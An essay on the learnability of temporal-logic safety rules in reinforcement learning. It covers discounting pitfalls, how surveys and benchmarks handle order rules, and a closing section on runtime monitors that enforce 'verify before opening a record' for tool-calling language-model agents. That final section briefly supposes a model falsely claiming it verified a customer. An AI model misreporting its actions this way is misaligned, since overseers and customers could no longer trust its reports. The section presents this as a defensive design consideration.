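Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which goes back to a 1984 paper by Valiant, is a standard in learning theory for what an agent can reliably learn. The user picks two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best possible. For example, if ε = 0.02, δ = 0.1 and the best policy succeeds 95% of the time, the algorithm must have at least a 90% chance of returning a policy that succeeds at least 93% of the time.

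The number of samples must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so the agent may break the rule any number of times while learning.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any trajectory settle whether the formula is true. For example, "visit A and then B within three moves" is finitary, but "eventually visit A" is not.

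For finitary formulas, the proof builds the product of the environment and an automaton, gives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and applies an existing algorithm for tasks of fixed length. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of samples has one term that grows with H³ and another with H⁴, where H is the deadline. Doubling the deadline therefore multiplies the bound by 8 to 16, before counting any growth in the automaton.

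### Two environments that look alike

For all other formulas, Yang and colleagues construct pairs of environments that a learner cannot tell apart in time. The simplest pair has three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g, and its goal is to reach h eventually. Once it enters h or q, it can never leave.

| Action in g | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
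| a₂ | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

Always choosing a₁ succeeds with certainty in environment 1 and always fails in environment 2. The learner knows that it is in one of the two, but not which. The argument has three steps:

1. The agent leaves g eventually, and the action with which it leaves leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. The success probabilities of any policy in the two environments therefore add up to 1. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is good enough in both.
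2. Until the learner sees a transition out of g, its data look the same in both environments. In at least one of them, its chance of choosing a good policy is then at most 1/2.
3. The probability of seeing no such transition in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ in one of the environments. For this to be at most δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

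With δ = 0.05, this is 230 samples for p = 0.01, about 23,000 for p = 0.0001 and about 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. The environments all have three states and two actions, so no number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the size of the environment is enough for all of them.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary by showing that each one has an endless pattern of behaviour whose verdict can be reversed at any point. For "eventually visit A", the pattern is to stay away from A. Doing so forever breaks the rule, but a visit to A at any time would satisfy it. For "no B before A", the pattern is to stay away from both. Doing so forever keeps the rule, but a visit to B at any time would break it. The construction labels the states so that g continues the pattern, one exit continues it forever, and the other reverses the verdict.

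### The missing deadline, not the order

The state constraint "never enter B" has the same pattern as "no B before A", because a robot that has visited neither place has kept both rules and breaks both if it enters B next. The construction gives the same pair of environments for both rules, with q labelled B and g and h unlabelled, so the state constraint is exactly as hard to learn as the order rule in these environments.

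Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a similar example, adapted from Alur and colleagues. An agent must stay in its starting state forever. One action always keeps it there, and another moves it to a different state with probability p. Until the agent has seen that transition, it cannot tell the actions apart. The requirement is a plain state constraint, with no order or timing.

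The theorem therefore doesn't support defining safety by states instead of trajectories. A PAC guarantee is possible for the trajectory rule "visit A and then B within three moves" but not for the state rule "never enter B". Tracking order can still increase the number of samples needed for a rule with a deadline, because the learner works on a product with more states.

The theorem doesn't apply to constraints on discounted cost, but only because discounting gives the distant future almost no weight. Barrier functions can keep a system safe without a time limit, but the designer supplies the model of how the system moves, so the agent doesn't have to learn it from samples.

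The theorem is also about the worst case. For each rule without a deadline, every learner fails in some environments, but many other environments may be easy. In the three-cell example, moves always succeed, and a robot that knows this needs to try each action in each cell only once. The theorem assumes the learner has no such information about the transition probabilities.

Yang and colleagues also ran fifteen existing algorithms, combining five ways of turning formulas into rewards with three ways of learning from them. In the three-state environment, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they estimated the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best. This probability rose towards 1 with more samples, but reaching 90% took more samples when p was smaller. Results were similar in a grid world with traps and cells where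 the robot could get stuck for a while. The proof shows that no future algorithm can avoid this dependence on p.

### What a designer can assume instead

One reply is to give every rule a deadline, but the guarantee then ends when the deadline passes. That may not matter for a machine with a limited service life, but a very long deadline is little better than none. If a fault occurs in 1% of ten-year lifetimes, an engineer would have to observe about 230 lifetimes to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

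Another approach is to assume a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If that bound is 0.001, a possible slip has at most a 5% chance of never appearing in 2,995 trials. Perez and colleagues describe methods from 2014 and 2019 that rely on such a bound.

Their own algorithm requires a related number, the recurrence time. An agent that follows a fixed policy in a finite environment eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The recurrence time is the number of steps after which the agent has visited every state of such a group twice with probability at least 1 − ε, under the slowest policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. In the example where one action lets the agent leave with probability p, the recurrence time is about 30,000 steps for p = 0.0001 and ε = 0.05.

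The algorithm counts the outcomes of each action and treats rarely tried actions as if they lead to success, so the agent keeps trying them until it has enough data to estimate their outcomes. The number of samples is polynomial if the bound can also depend on the recurrence time, and the agent doesn't need to be given the possible transitions in advance.

A designer who doesn't know the recurrence time can calculate an upper limit on it from the smallest transition probability, but this limit can be enormous. Perez and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 740 billion steps for ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

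Goodall and Belardinelli's assumption that danger appears within a fixed number of steps has a similar role. If an action causes a violation with probability 0.0001 each time the agent repeats it, the total risk passes 1% after 101 steps. If the probability is ten times smaller, this takes about 1,000 steps. Choosing the number of steps therefore means assuming that slower dangers don't exist. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing the number until the agent reaches the desired level of safety, but a test too short to reveal a danger can't show that the number is too small.

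Some researchers assume a generative model, which is a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state without travelling there first. Perez and colleagues attribute an algorithm of this kind to Voloshin and colleagues (2022). A simulator makes rare situations easier to study, and violations in it do no damage, but the theorem holds even when the learner has one. A slip with a probability of one in a million still occurs only about once in a million simulated attempts, so a PAC guarantee needs some further assumption. Goodall and Belardinelli also object that an agent in an unknown environment has no perfect simulator.

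### Objectives that settle gradually

The remaining option is to change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, consider any objective that gives each endless trajectory a score. The objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, then both H and the learning algorithm are computable.

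Discounted reward meets this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards after step H add at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the rewards after step 917 add less than 0.01. An LTL formula scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so two scores within 0.5 of each other must be equal. The formula is therefore uniformly continuous only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps determine whether it is true, which is the definition of a finitary formula.

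Yang and colleagues apply their result to discounted reward machines and two variants of LTL. In one variant, geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires after a random time. With a parameter of 0.1, for example, "eventually reach the goal" means reaching it before a deadline that is ten steps away on average. The designer gets a guarantee for this rule, but not for the original rule without a deadline.

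The guarantee is also limited, because the 2023 definition requires only a finite number of samples, not a polynomial one. The general proof treats every possible history up to step H as a separate state. With three cells and three actions, there are 9ᴴ histories of length H, or about 3.5 billion when H = 10. A reward machine avoids much of this growth because its automaton keeps only the relevant part of the history. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for learnability, since the paper also gives a learnable objective that does not meet it.

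A designer who insists on a rule without a deadline can still ask for a best-effort answer. Yang and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a 2019 method that returns a policy and an estimate of how far that policy may be from the best one. In the worst case the estimate is 1, which gives no information about the policy.

### How discounting changes an endless rule

Many algorithms approximate a rule that has no deadline with a discounted one, which can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot must never enter B and has two routes. Route 1 has a 1% risk at the first step and none afterwards. Route 2 has a 0.01% risk at every step, forever. If a violation costs 1 and ends the trajectory, the expected discounted costs are as follows.

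| Discount factor | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |
| 0.99 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.0100 | 0.0909 |
| None | 0.0100 | 1 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent prefers route 2, where it is certain to enter B eventually, over route 1, where it has a 99% chance of never entering B. It prefers route 1 only if γ is above about 0.9901. If the risk on route 2 were one in a million per step, γ would have to be above about 0.9999. The designer therefore needs to know the transition probabilities to choose a suitable discount factor.

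Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that learning becomes slow and can become unstable when γ is extremely close to 1. A neural network may also be unable to tell the best action from others with nearly equal estimated values.

Eventual discounting avoids the distortion for prohibitions. It assigns the same cost to every trajectory that breaks the rule, whether the violation comes at step 10 or step 10 million. The costs of the two routes are then in the ratio 0.01 to 1, the same as their probabilities of a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli use it to train their backup policy and prove that the policy with the lowest cost is also the safest. The learnability theorem still applies, because the agent still has to discover how likely rare violations are.

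For a rule such as patrolling, where the robot must keep returning to a place, eventual discounting lowers the value of a reward only according to how many rewards came before it. The robot loses nothing by taking a long time between visits. Suppose it receives 1 for each completed round, with γ = 0.9. A robot that patrols forever earns 10. If one route works forever with probability 90% and otherwise never works, it earns 9 on average. Another route works at first but breaks down for good with probability 1% in each round. It earns

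0.99 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.08.

The agent chooses the second route, although it is certain to break down there. At γ = 0.99, the averages are 90 and about 50, so it correctly chooses the first. Eventual discounting ranks policies correctly for a prohibition at any γ, but for patrolling it needs a high enough γ, and how high again depends on unknown probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) concludes the same about translations from LTL to eventual discounted rewards in general.

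### An early error in translating LTL into rewards

According to the appendix of Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper, Sadigh and colleagues were the first to propose LTL as an objective for model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns without building a model of the environment. Their 2014 method translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which reads infinite sequences and has one or more pairs of "good" and "bad" sets of states. The automaton accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits some good state infinitely often and the bad states only finitely often. The agent receives positive rewards for good states and negative rewards for bad ones.

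Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples in which this translation gives the wrong result. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they explain that such objectives concern long-term behaviour, not the frequency of rewards.

Rewarding each visit can lead an agent to choose a route that is less likely to satisfy the rule. Suppose a robot has to keep returning to a charging station. A short route takes two steps per visit but has a 40% chance of turning out to be permanently blocked. A long route takes ten steps and is always open. If each visit gives a reward of 1, the short route averages 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 per step and the long route averages 0.1. The agent therefore chooses the short route, which has a 60% chance of satisfying the rule, over the long route, which is certain to satisfy it.

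The 2018 paper replaces Rabin automata with limit-deterministic Büchi automata. These have no bad states and accept a sequence if it visits accepting states infinitely often. They may leave some jumps open at first, and the agent chooses these along with its ordinary actions. The method then turns the rule without a deadline into a task of reaching a goal. After each accepting transition, the trajectory ends in an artificial goal state with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent earns a reward only there. A robot that keeps returning to the charging station reaches this goal with probability 1 however long each trip takes, so the agent now prefers the long route.

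The probability of reaching the goal equals (1 − ζ) times the eventual discounted return with γ = ζ. The route that breaks down in 1% of rounds therefore still scores about 0.5 when ζ = 0.99, although its probability of satisfying the rule is 0. A high enough ζ corrects the ranking, but the agent then has to wait a long time for its reward. Even at ζ = 0.99, it needs 100 accepting transitions on average. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges this problem and addresses it with additional rewards along the way.

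The error was in the rewards, not in Rabin automata themselves. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) says that the original translation fails but that a designer can convert a Rabin automaton into a suitable Büchi automaton. Perez and colleagues can use Rabin automata directly because their algorithm learns a model of the environment and computes a policy from it.

### Average reward instead of discounting

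Recent work often replaces discounted reward with the long-run average reward per step. Delays alone then don't lower the objective, but the reward still needs memory of past steps. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. Under a memoryless reward, a car that visits once and then stays away has the same long-run average as a car that never visits, because one visit doesn't affect the average. No memoryless reward can therefore make the correct policies the only optimal ones.

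The paper proves that a reward machine can do this for every LTL formula, even when the transition probabilities are unknown. The machine tracks the rule's automaton and records which transitions the agent has seen. It gives a reward of 1 at each step while the agent stays in a group of states that satisfies the rule, judging by the transitions seen so far, and moves through that group in a prescribed way. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine can be about as small as the automaton. Otherwise its size is exponential.

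The paper also shows how to learn the best policy in the limit. In round k, the agent solves a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². These bounds have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every successful round returns an optimal policy, but nobody can tell from the data when that round has been reached. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem because it gives no limit on the number of samples needed.

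Kazemi and colleagues (2026) use average reward for agents that learn over one continuous run, without being reset to the starting state. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or a slightly weaker condition. A naive product of the environment and an automaton can break this assumption, because the automaton may never return to an earlier state. They therefore construct reward machines that preserve it. The agent can also maximise a separate average reward, choosing among the policies most likely to satisfy the rule. Convergence is again guaranteed only in the limit.

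The method covers only absolute liveness rules. If a trajectory satisfies such a rule, it still does after any finite sequence of steps is added to its start. Patrolling qualifies, and so does the lax reading of "visit A and then B", since a robot that enters B too early can still go to A and return to B. "Never enter B" and the strict reading don't qualify, because an early visit to B permanently violates them.

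## How surveys, benchmarks and work on software agents treat the two

In the August 2017 preprint of their shielding paper, Alshiekh and colleagues described the views of safety in reinforcement learning and in formal methods as "complementing yet mostly isolated". They dropped the phrase from the 2018 conference version but still reviewed the two literatures under separate headings.

They also defined safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety rule in temporal logic, both during learning and afterwards. Their definition is narrower than García and Fernández's from three years earlier, which leaves open what the constraint is and when it applies. The narrower definition excludes most of the methods that the earlier one was written to cover.

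### What the surveys classify

García and Fernández sort methods by what they change. One branch changes what the agent maximises, and the other changes how it explores.

Most of the criteria in the first branch measure risk through the return. In an example García and Fernández take from Heger, one policy has an average return of about 311 but may earn only 44, while another always earns about 310. An agent that maximises its average return prefers the first policy, and one that maximises its worst outcome prefers the second. Neither criterion helps with a rule about the order of visits, because the closed tours S-A-S-B-S and S-B-S-A-S have the same undiscounted return and so look equally risky. García and Fernández themselves consider constraints on the return or its variance unsuitable for most risky domains.

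The second branch covers agents that start with outside knowledge, learn from demonstrations, take advice from a teacher or use a measure of risk to explore. The classification has no category for temporal logic or formal methods. A shield, which enforces rules written in temporal logic, would still fit into the classification, because Alshiekh and colleagues compare their shield to a teacher who steps in only when necessary.

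One of the applications that García and Fernández survey may well have involved order rules. The system helped New York State collect taxes under legal, business and resource constraints, and tax collection laws often fix an order. For example, an authority normally has to demand payment before it seizes property. If the agent's state records whether the demand has been sent, the rule is a ban on seizure in states where it hasn't, which doesn't require temporal logic. Some order rules may therefore be hidden in ordinary applications because an engineer has already put the relevant history into the state.

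Gu and colleagues give formal methods much more space. They list five families of methods for finding a safe policy, and formal methods have 13 of the 45 references in that list, more than any other family. But they state the problem as a constrained MDP, with a cost function and a limit for each constraint. They thus treat formal methods as a way to find a policy rather than as a source of different requirements. A rule about order fits this problem only after someone has turned it into a cost, although Gu and colleagues do call cost "one way of encoding safety".

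Wachi and colleagues surveyed constraint formulations because earlier surveys had concentrated on methods. They restrict their theory to numerical constraints, even though theirs is the survey where readers would most expect to find rules about order. They mention formal languages in two sentences of a short section on other work, where they call them useful for bringing human knowledge into learning and credit them with leading to shields.

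Wachi and colleagues could have included order rules by adding the automaton to the state, which makes the state space larger. "No B before A" then fits their joint chance constraint, with the "broken" pairs as the unsafe states. The requirement to finish the mission also fits, because their episodes have a fixed length. The designer adds the time to the state and assigns a cost of 1 at the last step if the robot has not completed the mission, and 0 otherwise. The expected cost at the last step is then the probability of failure, which their fourth formulation can limit directly.

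Textbooks now treat safety as a standard topic. Bista's textbook covers it alongside multi-agent and hierarchical learning, and lists safety constraints and action filtering among its recurring themes. A shield also filters actions, so the two literatures share techniques even where they state their requirements differently.

Papers also cite work from across the divide. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on shields, cites both García and Fernández's survey and Gu and colleagues'. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by researchers in formal methods, divides the field into shaping the reward, adding a cost function and blocking unsafe actions. These too are categories of method, and any of the three could be used to enforce an order rule or a ban on states. "Mostly isolated" is therefore too strong for who reads whom today, but it still fits how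 the surveys set out the problem.

### Three kinds of specification

In the doctoral thesis *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) distinguishes three kinds of safety specification: avoiding unsafe states, staying in safe states, and complying with rules written in temporal logic.

Avoiding unsafe states and staying in safe ones can describe the same boundary, but they lead to different calculations. To check that a car avoids unsafe states, a program can compute every position the car might reach in the next few seconds and test whether any is unsafe. To show that the car can stay safe indefinitely, the program needs a controlled invariant set.

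Krasowski writes the general form of a safety specification as

G(¬Φ),

where Φ is a temporal formula that describes a situation to avoid. If Φ says only that the vehicle is in an unsafe state, the result is an ordinary state constraint, so the same framework covers both kinds of rule.

This general form, G(¬Φ), cannot express the order rule "no B before A" if Φ is built only from the labels A and B and the operators that Krasowski introduces (always, eventually and until). Those operators refer only to the present and the future, and G(¬Φ) requires Φ to be false at every step. A trajectory that satisfies G(¬Φ) therefore still satisfies it after its first few steps are deleted. The trajectory S, A, S, B satisfies the order rule, but deleting its first two steps leaves S, B, which breaks the rule.

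There are two easy remedies. The designer can add an operator that looks back, such as "once", which is true if something has happened at any step so far. The rule then becomes

G ¬(B ∧ ¬once A).

Alternatively, the designer can add a label that records the visit to A, which serves as a bit of memory. Many traffic rules need neither remedy because they begin with an event that can happen at any time. For example, "Whenever another vessel approaches on a crossing course, give way" means the same thing whichever step it is evaluated from.

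Krasowski's own projects cover both temporal rules and sets of states. In one, Krasowski and Althoff translated the rules for avoiding collisions at sea into temporal logic, then checked about 500 encounters between vessels in recorded traffic and found a plausibly high rate of compliance. This tested the translation, since a formula that most competent crews appeared to violate would probably have been wrong. In a later project, they trained an agent to steer a vessel on the open sea while complying with the formalised rules during training and deployment. An emergency controller takes over when another vessel fails to give way.

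The formal literature also has a divide between simple and complex requirements. Krasowski sorts methods by strength of assurance into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees, and reports that most methods with hard guarantees can handle only safe or unsafe sets. Researchers who want proofs may therefore work with state constraints, as others do, because they are easier to handle.

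### What a benchmark score measures

Benchmarks influence which requirements researchers work on, because a new method usually has to do well on an existing test. Gu and colleagues list several benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, including Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They describe these benchmarks by their reward and cost functions. A method does well if it gets a high return and keeps its cost low.

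Goodall and Belardinelli instead used the MASA-Safe-RL library for experiments in which an automaton can track the rule. They measured safety as the share of episodes in which the agent followed the rule.

The three-cell mission shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose four robots each have five moves. No cell is unsafe in itself, so a benchmark that counts steps in unsafe cells gives every robot a cost of 0.

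| Robot | Cost | Keeps "no B before A" | Completes the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at S | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Goes to B, then to A | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Follows the best memoryless policy | 0 | 57.7% | 38.5% |
| Has one bit of memory | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The cost does not measure the order here. Both columns of percentages are needed, because a robot can obey the prohibition perfectly by doing nothing.

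The table also suggests a way to test whether an agent uses the past. No memoryless robot can complete this mission in more than 38.5% of episodes, so a robot that clearly exceeds that rate must have some record of what it did, or at least a clock. A benchmark for order rules would be easier to interpret if it reported this limit for each task. Without it, a robot may score high only because the layout takes it through A on its way to B.

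A good score on a cost benchmark can be useful evidence about the learning algorithm, even though it doesn't show whether the trained policy respects an order. The same algorithm can run on the product MDP, where breaking the order rule has a cost. But it may not do as well there, because many costs build up over an episode and give the agent frequent feedback, whereas an order violation happens at most once and cannot be undone. The experiments by Manganaris and colleagues are a reason for caution, because a discounted sum of costs worked far worse in them than a learned safety margin.

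Researchers in formal methods have not always tested the rules that their methods allow, either. In the shielding experiments described earlier, the order of visits was part of the reward, and the shield enforced other rules. In the conference version of that paper, only the water tank test has a safety rule that requires memory.

Even a benchmark with the right rule needs enough episodes. Suppose an agent must obey a rule about which of two places it visits first in at least 99% of episodes, and it is tested on 100 independent episodes. An agent that breaks the rule 2% of the time, twice the permitted rate, has a 40% chance of at most one violation and would then appear to meet the standard. Tests of state constraints have the same problem, but they can sometimes also report how close the agent came to danger. An order rule may have no near misses to measure.

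### Why the two literatures have stayed apart

Researchers limit costs for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning is most useful when nobody has a good model of the environment, and a cost limit doesn't require one. For this reason, Krasowski considers soft constraints an advantage for tasks where a violation is not catastrophic. The agent needs only a number after each step, which a neural network can learn to predict from camera images or joint angles. Costs also fit into existing reward algorithms.

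Formal methods require more knowledge of the environment up front. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful abstraction of a physical environment is hard to obtain and that using one takes a lot of computation. They call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable, because if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, there must be some way to determine which actions are permitted. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that classical shields are reasonable only for known environments or simple rules.

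*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* attributes the limited use of shields to a lack of software that connects them with standard learning libraries, and notes that applying them typically takes expertise in formal methods. If this is right, better software could remove part of the separation without any new theory. It would not supply the missing model of the environment, though, so the lack of software cannot be the whole explanation.

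Goodall and Belardinelli consider cost limits often inappropriate where safety is critical, because the limits hold only on average. The tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives this reason for using formal methods instead: "Provide strict guarantees through proofs." A proof requires an exact statement of what the agent must do, so these researchers have to write the requirement down first.

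More detailed requirements can give the agent more freedom. Krasowski and colleagues trained an agent to drive through urban intersections and tested it with parts of its safety check switched on and off. The agent reached its goal more often when lane changes and lane following were checked, but much less often when the check also decided whether it was safe to cross the intersection. Krasowski attributes the drop to a definition of safety that ignored right of way.

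Right of way is largely a rule about order, since it determines which car goes first. A car that cannot count on others to respect it has to assume that any approaching vehicle may pull out, so it waits when it could have gone. The gain from a better rule depends on other drivers respecting right of way. If they don't, a less cautious agent may be in danger, which is why Krasowski's vessel has an emergency controller.

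The two groups also overlap more than you would expect from their arguments. Goodall and Belardinelli divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that include safety in the learning objective and methods that change the agent's actions from outside. They place cost limits in the first category and shields in the second, but the first also contains work that uses LTL. A designer can choose how precisely to state a requirement separately from how strictly the system enforces it. For example, a designer could use a soft penalty to discourage the agent from doing things in the wrong order, or prove that it will never enter a banned state.

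### Order rules for language-model agents

The same questions arise for software agents built on language models, which act by calling tools. These tools are programs that search a database, send a message or make a payment. For example, a software agent in a call centre might be required to verify a customer's identity before it opens that customer's record. This rule has the form "no B before A", where A is a successful verification and B is opening the record.

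A check on single actions cannot enforce this rule. If it looks only at the request to open a record, it can either allow all such requests, which lets the agent skip the verification, or refuse them all, which stops the agent from doing its job. The designer faced the same choice when deciding which of the three cells to forbid.

Unlike the three-cell robot, the agent usually has the information it needs. A language model chooses its next action after reading the conversation so far, including its earlier tool calls and their results. If we count this transcript as the state, the order rule is already a state rule, and a memoryless policy can follow it. But the agent may still break the rule if the model overlooks an earlier event in a long transcript, or if the program that runs the agent shortens the transcript to save space.

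A separate monitor can keep its own record. It notes each successful verification and blocks a request to open a record if the verification is missing. Two details of the design matter:

- The monitor should rely on the result returned by the verification tool, not on the model's statement that it has checked the customer. Otherwise, a false statement by the model has the same effect as the faulty detector that reported a visit to A.
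- One bit of memory is not enough if the agent deals with several people. After verifying Ms Adams, it could open Mr Brown's record. The monitor needs a bit for each customer, as the courier did for each parcel, but in practice the program only has to keep a list of names.

This monitor avoids the main difficulty of shields for robots, which is the need for a model of the environment. It doesn't need one because opening a record is the agent's own action, and the agent can always choose not to do it. A customer can't force the agent into B the way a gust of wind might push a drone into a bad state. If the labels are correct and every request passes through the monitor, the rule holds from the first conversation.

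The advantage disappears when the rule requires an action instead of forbidding one. An agent can break the rule "Record every access in the log within five minutes" because the logging service is down, so any guarantee depends on how reliable that service is. Refusing to act may also be dangerous. The aircraft emergency procedures in AeroCopilotBench must be followed in a set order, but an assistant that blocks every doubtful step could leave the crew without help during the emergency. The monitor would then have to find a safe alternative, which requires knowledge of the aircraft.

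Designers can also try to teach the rule during training. Wachi and colleagues discuss using safe reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models, and cite Safe RLHF, a method that balances helpful answers against harmful ones. A cost function computed over the whole transcript could penalise opening a record too early, but a limit on the expected cost would permit some violations. If the agent opens a record too early in 1% of conversations and handles 10,000 conversations a day, that is about 100 violations a day. Training would still be useful alongside a monitor, because an agent that has learned to verify customers first makes fewer requests the monitor has to block.
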